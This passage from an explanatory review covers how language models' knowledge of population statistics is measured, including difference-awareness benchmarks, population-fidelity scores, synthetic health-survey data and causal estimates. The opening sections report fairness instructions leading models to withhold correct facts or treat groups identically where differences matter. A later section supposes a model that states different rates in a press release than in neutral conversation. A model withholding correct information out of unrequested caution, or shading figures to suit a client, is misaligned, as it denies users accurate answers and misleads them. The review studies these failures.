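These drops show that an instruction about fairness can keep a correct fact out of the answer. The model can't have lost its knowledge of occupations, since a prompt doesn't change what a model has learned. Some of the prompts came close to telling the model to leave such facts out. One stated that the law forbade taking any protected characteristic into account, a sensible rule for loan decisions that becomes confusing when the question is about labour statistics.

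The opposite kind of prompt, which encouraged models to recognise differences, raised their DiffAware scores but lowered their CtxtAware scores, meaning that the models also found differences where there were none.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, reran the four normative tests on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply. In their remedy, the model first decides whether the situation calls for treating the groups differently, and then answers the question. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, this method had the highest DiffAware score of the five they compared.

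The gain doesn't quite establish their explanation. Different treatment is correct for half of the questions, but many models heavily favoured one answer in the first step. Llama 3 8B chose different treatment for at least 98.9% of the questions on every test. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 97% of the affirmative action questions and 11% of those on cultural appropriation. A model that favours groups more often will find more of the real differences even if it can't tell when they matter. On two of the four tests, giving models the correct label for the first step instead of the opposite one made little difference to their final answers.

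Zhang and colleagues left out the descriptive tests because a model might fail them because it lacks knowledge rather than because it has a habit of equal treatment. That makes sense for their purpose, but their results can't show whether such a habit lowers scores on population questions.

### Whether fairness training explains low population scores

Developers train models to avoid prejudice, and this training might lead a model to give similar rates for every group or avoid giving a definite answer. If so, the low scores on the US population benchmark could reflect this training more than a lack of knowledge.

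Most of the models that Plečko and colleagues tested scored only slightly lower on the 118 tasks that mention sex or race than on the other 51, and scores were low on both. This is fairly good evidence that fairness training isn't the whole explanation, because reluctance to talk about sex or race can't explain why a model gets the rate of asthma by state or debt by age wrong.

The comparison is much less informative about whether fairness training has some effect, because the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, and that alone could produce a modest gap. Of the 118 tasks that mention sex or race, 86 combine two to five traits, compared with only 8 of the other 51. Suppose a model scored 41 on every one-trait task and 33 on every task with several traits, which were the best averages among the open-weight models. It would average 35 on the tasks that mention sex or race and 40 on the others,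 even though mentioning sex or race made no difference to its scores.

Other differences between the tasks could hide a real effect of fairness training. Models did best on the census, arrest, occupation and degree data, and 13 of the 17 one-trait tasks from these sources mention sex or race. If those tasks are easier for some other reason, such as the data being available in published tables, they would raise the average for tasks that mention sex or race, where fairness training should do the most harm.

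The split can't detect caution that affects both sets. A model might avoid saying how many people of a given age have used heroin, or how many people on low incomes have depression, even though neither question mentions sex or race. Averages can also hide opposite effects. Making groups look more alike would lower a model's score where it had the differences about right, but raise it where it had exaggerated them.

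Base models haven't had the later training in which developers usually work on fairness. If that training were the main cause of the low scores, base models should score higher than their instruction-tuned versions. On the tasks with several traits, Plečko and colleagues found that the tuned version did at least as well in every model family they compared. But tuning also changes much else, including how well a model follows the question format, and gains from those changes could hide a loss caused by the work on fairness.

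Fairness training of this kind should make a model underestimate the differences between men and women, or between racial groups, without affecting its estimates for age groups or states. A more direct test would compare the gaps in a model's stated rates with the gaps in the survey for both sets of groups, using matching outcomes and numbers of traits. Researchers could then add a debiasing prompt and see whether the gaps in the model's rates shrink. The benchmark's scores don't distinguish this kind of error from others, because a model loses as many points for making two groups too similar as for making them too different by the same amount.

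The instruction-tuned models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested exaggerated the differences between the groups they simulated. There is little evidence on the size of such gaps, but it doesn't suggest that models generally understate them.

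## Misjudging reliability by using one score for the other

People deciding whether to trust a model's answer usually have only published scores to go on, and a score is evidence about the kind of question used in its test. Applying the score to another kind of question can make a badly informed model look reliable. It can also make a model look dishonest or evasive when it is merely wrong, or even when it gave the best possible answer.

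### A factuality score and a personal risk

In the example from Plečko and colleagues, a 45-year-old woman with persistent fatigue wants to know how common diabetes is among women like her. She might choose a model because it leads a factuality ranking, but the ranking doesn't measure how close a model's percentages are to the true ones. It would be a sensible guide if she were asking which blood test detects diabetes, because that question has an agreed answer. A single model can score very differently on the two kinds of question, as Claude Opus 5 does on African culture and African statistics.

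The ranking may still help her. Models trained with more computing power tend to know more facts. Larger models also tend to predict populations better, as Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) found when they compared 18 models' predictions of policy opinions with a US election survey. The model at the top of a factuality ranking may therefore be the best one available to her, but its percentage may still be inaccurate. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini beat the open-weight models on the US population benchmark but did worse than a list of national averages.

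Even a model with a high population score could give her the wrong probability. BRFSS counts people who report a diagnosis, and she presumably has none, since she is wondering whether she has diabetes. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 12% of women like her have a diagnosis and another 4% have the disease without knowing it. Of 100 such women, 88 have no diagnosis, and 4 of those 88 have diabetes. Her baseline probability is therefore 4.5%, but a model that matched the survey perfectly would give her 12%.

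The baseline also leaves out her fatigue. Suppose fatigue is twice as common among women with undiagnosed diabetes as among women without diabetes. By Bayes' rule, her odds double from 4 : 84 to 8 : 84, a probability of 8.7%. Starting from 12%, the same doubling of the odds gives 21%. This error matters if it changes what she does next. A doctor might order a blood test at either figure, but a model's answer of 0.5% could persuade her not to see a doctor.

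### Matching the average but not the groups

A model can match a population's average answer while predicting every individual's answer wrongly. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) describes a model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 51% for every respondent. If half of the respondents say yes and half say no, the model gives "yes" a probability of 49% for the first half and 51% for the second. The average is 50%, which matches the survey result.

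Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, found a related pattern in real models. They used questions about happiness, left-right political position, attendance at religious services, and trust in other people from three rounds of the World Values Survey, held between 1995 and 2018 in Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States. They grouped respondents by country, survey round, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and merged small groups until each had at least 20 members. This left 687 groups for most questions. GPT-3, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B then completed interviews in which the respondent had already given these details.

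Most of the language models' answers were far from the survey's. A simple statistical model that used the same traits did better, and randomly reassigned survey answers did only slightly worse than the language models. The language models also gave similar answers for different groups. On happiness, the median distance between two groups' answers was 0.033 for Mixtral, compared with 0.115 for real groups.

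Boelaert and colleagues use the term "machine bias" for a pattern in which a model gives nearly everyone the same answer on each topic, and the groups which that answer fits change unpredictably from one topic to the next. Many critics had expected models to favour particular social groups. With machine bias, a group can look well represented just because its members are close to the model's usual answer. The even splits that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found can have the same effect, because a model that always answers near 50–50 will most resemble whichever group is most evenly divided.

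### Accuracy, variation and structure

In September 2026, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues built on this work in *Population Fidelity*. They use the same survey, groups and measure of distance:

D = Σ(k) |P(k) − M(k)| / (K − 1)

K is the number of possible answers, and P(k) and M(k) are the shares of real and simulated people who chose one of the first k answers. This is the Wasserstein distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If a model moves 30% of a group from "very happy" to "quite happy", the distance is 0.1, compared with 0.3 if it moves them to "not at all happy".

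From these distances, da Silva and colleagues calculate three scores:

Accuracy = 1 − (average distance between each group's real and simulated answers)

Adaptability = min(A, 1/A), where A = (median distance between simulated groups) / (median distance between real groups)

Structure = max(0, ρ)

Adaptability measures whether the groups differ by the right amount overall. It penalizes halving the real differences as much as doubling them. Structure is measured by ρ, the rank correlation between the distances separating each pair of groups in the survey and the same distances in the model's answers. It is high when the pairs that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the model's answers.

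The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so it is zero if any of them is zero. A separate measure, centre alignment, compares the average of all the simulated groups with the average of all the real ones.

The paper illustrates the scores with three invented groups whose average positions on a scale from 0 to 10 are 4, 5 and 6. The table shows the paper's three imaginary models and a fourth in the last row. All four match the overall average exactly.

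| What the model does | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every group the same answers | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerates the differences | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Swaps the middle and highest groups | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps the lowest and highest groups | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the first three models, but the other two scores do. The last row shows a weakness in the method. The structure score depends on how far apart the groups are, not on which is higher, so a model that reverses the groups' left-right order gets the best overall score in the table. A high score therefore needs a separate check on direction. This weakness can't explain low scores, because it only raises scores.

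### What the 164 combinations showed

Da Silva and colleagues tested six open-weight models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters: two from the Gemma 4 family, two from Qwen3-VL, Llama 3.2 3B and Muse Glimmer 30B. They tested each model as released, after fine-tuning for Germany and after fine-tuning for Mexico. Two sets of Mixtral answers, included for comparison, brought the total to 20 versions. They elicited each version's answers to four questions in two ways, using next-token probabilities and sampled answers, which gave 160 combinations. GPT-5.6 Terra, which they could test only with sampled answers, added four more.

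Median accuracy was 0.83, but median structure was only 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the 164 combinations.

The model's accuracy of 0.83 is lower than that of a rule that gives every group the average answer of all the groups. That rule scores between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and it matched or beat the model in 157 combinations. In the median case, the model's error was 56% larger than the rule's. Most of the model's accuracy thus came from being near the overall average.

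With Mixtral excluded, the unmodified models made groups too similar in 43 of 52 combinations and too different in nine. The exaggeration that Grief-Albert and colleagues found on economic questions is therefore not universal. Exaggerated differences didn't indicate better knowledge either, because ρ exceeded 0.1 in only one of those nine combinations.

The median describes mostly small or modified models, because 96 of the 164 combinations come from fine-tuned versions and only four from GPT-5.6 Terra. The structure score also isn't adjusted for chance differences between samples. The happiness question has about 39 respondents per group, and by a rough calculation, two samples of that size from the same population would typically be 0.05 or 0.06 apart. That is about half the median distance between the survey's groups, so even a model that gave the true rates would fall short of a perfect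 score.

Higher scores are possible, though. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.73 overall on religious attendance, which requires a structure score of at least 0.38, while GPT-3 scored zero. Across 120 comparisons, covering 30 demographic categories on each of the four questions, Terra had the better structure in 109 but the better centre alignment in only 54. Someone who looked only at averages would have missed most of the improvement. The two models differ in too many ways to tell what caused the improvement.

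All these results come from models playing respondents, and chat models are generally worse at this than at stating percentages. The results are good evidence against using simulated respondents to compare groups, but weaker evidence about how the same models would answer a direct question about which groups attend services most often.

### Fine-tuning for Mexico

Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned the models for Mexico on 50 other questions from the survey and 1,000 paraphrases of them. Each had a single target answer derived from the responses of Mexicans as a whole. The researchers then compared each fine-tuned model with its original on the Mexican groups, making 48 comparisons.

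On average, centre alignment improved by 0.038, but the overall score fell by 0.010. The median adaptability score dropped from 0.62 to 0.42, and structure hardly changed. This is a likely result of training on one answer per question, since the model learns what Mexicans typically answer and gives that answer for more of them. A developer who checked only the national average would have reported a success. The overall score fell too little to count as clear harm, but it rose in only 18 of the 48 comparisons. Fine-tuning for Germany moved the average 0.084 further from the survey's.

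Training on whole distributions may work better. The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 6,841 distributions of answers from 46 countries, and its median overall score rose from 0.26 to 0.33. But the training data included the happiness and trust questions for four of the five test countries, so part of the gain may be recall. Training the same model on answers from American subgroups lowered its score to 0.17, so knowledge of how groups differ in one country may not carry over to others.

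### A survey with no uninsured people

An average over many questions can hide a serious error in one of them. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate imitation records for the BRFSS, a US health survey, with 6,220 for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi. Over 14 questions, GPT-4.1's Colorado records had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.022 from the real survey, but none of the people GPT-4.1 invented lacked health insurance.

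To build a population for every census tract, the researchers reweighted the records to match each tract's census totals for age, race, sex, income and education. Reweighting can correct a sample with too few young people, but it can't supply a category missing from the sample, because zero people multiplied by any weight is zero.

The same records were much better for comparing health across tracts. In Colorado, both models made people too healthy, but the share of people in fair or poor health in each tract correlated with official estimates at 0.77 for GPT-4.1 and 0.74 for Gemini. In Mississippi, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, slightly above the 0.83 for a population built from the real survey. For insurance, they ranged from −0.08 to 0.26 across the two states. The real census totals contributed to the high correlations for health, but they could help only because the models had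 linked traits such as age and income to health in roughly the right way. A health department could have used the records to find the tracts in the worst health, but not to count people without insurance.

Repeating the simulation wouldn't necessarily reveal such errors, because a model can give consistent answers that are inaccurate. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, had models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answer surveys as cybersecurity staff, with ten runs per model. The answers were consistent from run to run, but they differed systematically from those of real experts and varied less than the experts' answers did. The comparison with individuals was small, with only six experts taking part.

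### A poor population score and untruthfulness

Plečko and colleagues conclude that models' statistics are "consistently and substantially misaligned with the ground truth". "Misaligned" here means only that the models' numbers differ from the survey's. In AI safety, the word usually describes a system that pursues the wrong aims.

If a model tells a user the rate is 45% when it is 10%, that false statement counts against its truthfulness. Many population scores don't involve any such statement. When testers read the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A and B, the model isn't telling anyone anything. And when a survey asks how happy the respondent is, a model playing the respondent has no fact to get wrong. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues similarly distinguish survey responses from question answering, which mostly tests knowledge.

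Plečko and colleagues offer no "I don't know" option, so the format can also force a model to give a figure. A model that would tell a user it has no reliable figure must still pick one, and it gets the same low score as a model that would confidently state the wrong number. A test of how often a model misleads people about rates has to let the model abstain and count its abstentions.

A false percentage doesn't show that a model is dishonest. Testers could adapt Ren and colleagues' honesty test from facts to rates. A model that answers 20% every time it is asked in neutral terms, but 5% when it writes a company's press release, is dishonest even if the true rate is 5%.

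Low accuracy in predicting individuals' answers is also easy to misread. *SocioBench* (2025), which draws on more than 480,000 respondents from over 30 countries, reports that models get only 30% to 40% of individual respondents' answers right. If 35% of people choose the most popular of five answers, always picking that answer is right 35% of the time, and no one can do better without knowing more about them. Knowing the respondents' traits helps, but the models' accuracy still means little unless it is compared with that of a program trained on the same traits.

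### A percentage marked as evasion

A model asked for the sex of a randomly chosen computer science graduate from 2020–21 might reply that there is a 78% chance the graduate is a man. A grader with "male" as the reference answer could mark both this reply and replies such as "It's impossible to know" as "not attempted", even though only the 78% reply gives a figure that someone can check.

Forecasters separate the two with a score based on squared error. The outcome counts as 1 if the graduate is a man and 0 if not. If the true share of men is r and the model answers p, the average squared error is

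(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The first part is zero only when p equals r. The second part comes from differences among the graduates, and population knowledge cannot reduce it.

| Reply | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 100% male | 0.219 |
| 78% male | 0.171 |
| 50% male | 0.250 |

The accurate percentage gets the best score and the noncommittal 50% gets the worst, so a test scored this way rewards hedging only when it is informative.

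Tests that simulate respondents can also lose hedged replies. Da Silva and colleagues discarded any sampled answer that didn't clearly match one of the options, so a reply split between two options would not have counted. At least 92.6% of answers were valid for every model, which limits the effect on their results. In a test with many more discarded replies, the remaining answers could overstate how often a model commits to one option.

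For the 45-year-old, the most useful reply might be that about 4% or 5% of women like her who haven't been diagnosed with diabetes have it, that her fatigue makes it somewhat more likely, and that a blood test would show whether she does. A grader who wanted a yes or no would mark this reply as a failure to answer. "Many factors affect your risk" is also a hedge, but it doesn't help her decide what to do.

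### Wrong frequencies and causal claims

The woman might next ask how much her risk would fall if she took up exercise. Plečko and colleagues argue that a model's answer to such a causal question isn't guaranteed to be correct unless the model has the right observed frequencies. They describe the world with a structural causal model, in which a function determines each variable from its causes and from unobserved background factors. An intervention, such as making everyone exercise, replaces one function with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

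The table adds exercise to the invented town of 1,000 adults and shows how many people in each group have diabetes.

| | Exercise | No exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 9 of 300 (3%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| 45 and over | 15 of 100 (15%) | 81 of 300 (27%) |
| All | 24 of 400 (6%) | 96 of 600 (16%) |

Diabetes is ten percentage points less common among people who exercise, but those people are also younger. Suppose age is the only thing that affects both exercise and diabetes, and that diabetes itself doesn't affect exercise. The effect of exercise then comes from averaging the rates over the whole town's ages:

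Everyone exercises: 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 15% = 7.8%

Nobody exercises: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 27% = 13.8%

Exercise lowers the diabetes rate by six points rather than ten. Calculating this requires both the frequencies and the causal assumptions. The same table could arise if exercise had no effect and diabetes made people stop exercising, in which case an exercise programme would prevent no cases. With the original assumptions but different frequencies, the effect could be larger or smaller than six points. These two cases correspond to the two halves of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem.

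A model with inaccurate frequencies can still get the effect right. Suppose it overestimates all four rates by five points. It would put diabetes at 12.8% if everyone exercised and 18.8% if nobody did. Both figures are too high, but the difference is still the correct six points. If the model overestimated only the rate for older people who exercise, at 20% instead of 15%, it would put the effect at four points. More generally, if the age shares are right and no rate is off by more than e points, this method gives an effect within 2e points of the true one.

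Other methods are more sensitive to error. One weights each person by one divided by the probability that someone of that age has the same exercise status. A quarter of the older adults exercise, so each older adult who exercises counts as four people. If a model put that share at 10%, each would count as ten. The simplest version of the method would then give a diabetes rate of 16.8% if everyone exercised and 12.0% if nobody did, so exercise would appear to cause diabetes.

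In a randomised experiment, the researchers set this probability themselves, so they don't need a model to estimate it. They can use a model's predictions to reduce noise and correct them with the participants' actual results. With that correction, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Plečko and colleagues' doubts about using language models in causal research therefore apply most strongly to studies without random assignment.

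A model that has learned an effect from a published trial still needs the right frequencies to apply it. Suppose a trial found that an exercise programme prevented a third of new diabetes cases. To estimate the programme's benefit for the woman, the model would also need her own risk of developing diabetes. If her ten-year risk is 3%, the programme would lower it by one percentage point, but a model that puts her risk at 12% would give the reduction as four points.

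### Matching claims to evidence

| Claim about a model | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| It gets facts right in a field | Shares of right, wrong and abstaining answers to factual questions in that field | A population score |
| It knows a national rate | Its stated percentage, compared with a survey that uses the same definition | A factuality score |
| It knows how groups differ | Smaller errors than the mean baseline, and the right groups ranked higher | A match with the national average |
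| It can estimate the rate for people with several given traits | Errors on combinations of those traits, including unpublished ones | Good results on one trait at a time |
| It can stand in for survey respondents | Sampled answers that match real answers within each group | Accurate stated percentages |
| It can predict what one person will answer | Higher accuracy than a program trained on the same traits | A match with the group's distribution |
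| It is honest about rates | The same figures under pressure as in neutral conversations | Any accuracy score |
| It can predict the effect of an intervention | Agreement with trials published after its training | Accurate observed rates |

Any report on a model's population knowledge should name the population and the year. The prompt should name them too, as in the interviews da Silva and colleagues used.

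The report should also describe how the testers questioned the model, including the exact wording of the prompt. Shor and colleagues found severe sensitivity to wording even when the content stayed the same. In *Population Fidelity*, next-token probabilities and sampled answers ranked the 20 versions fairly similarly on the overall score, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.88. The correlations for adaptability were as low as 0.50, so testers can safely compare how strongly two models exaggerate or flatten group differences only if they questioned both in the same way.

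Finally, the report should give a simple baseline's result next to the model's. An invented example with all four details might read: "We asked the model, without web access, to state the percentage of US adults with diagnosed diabetes in 2023, by age and sex. Its answers differed from the BRFSS figures by four percentage points on average. Using the national rate for every group would have given an average error of six points."
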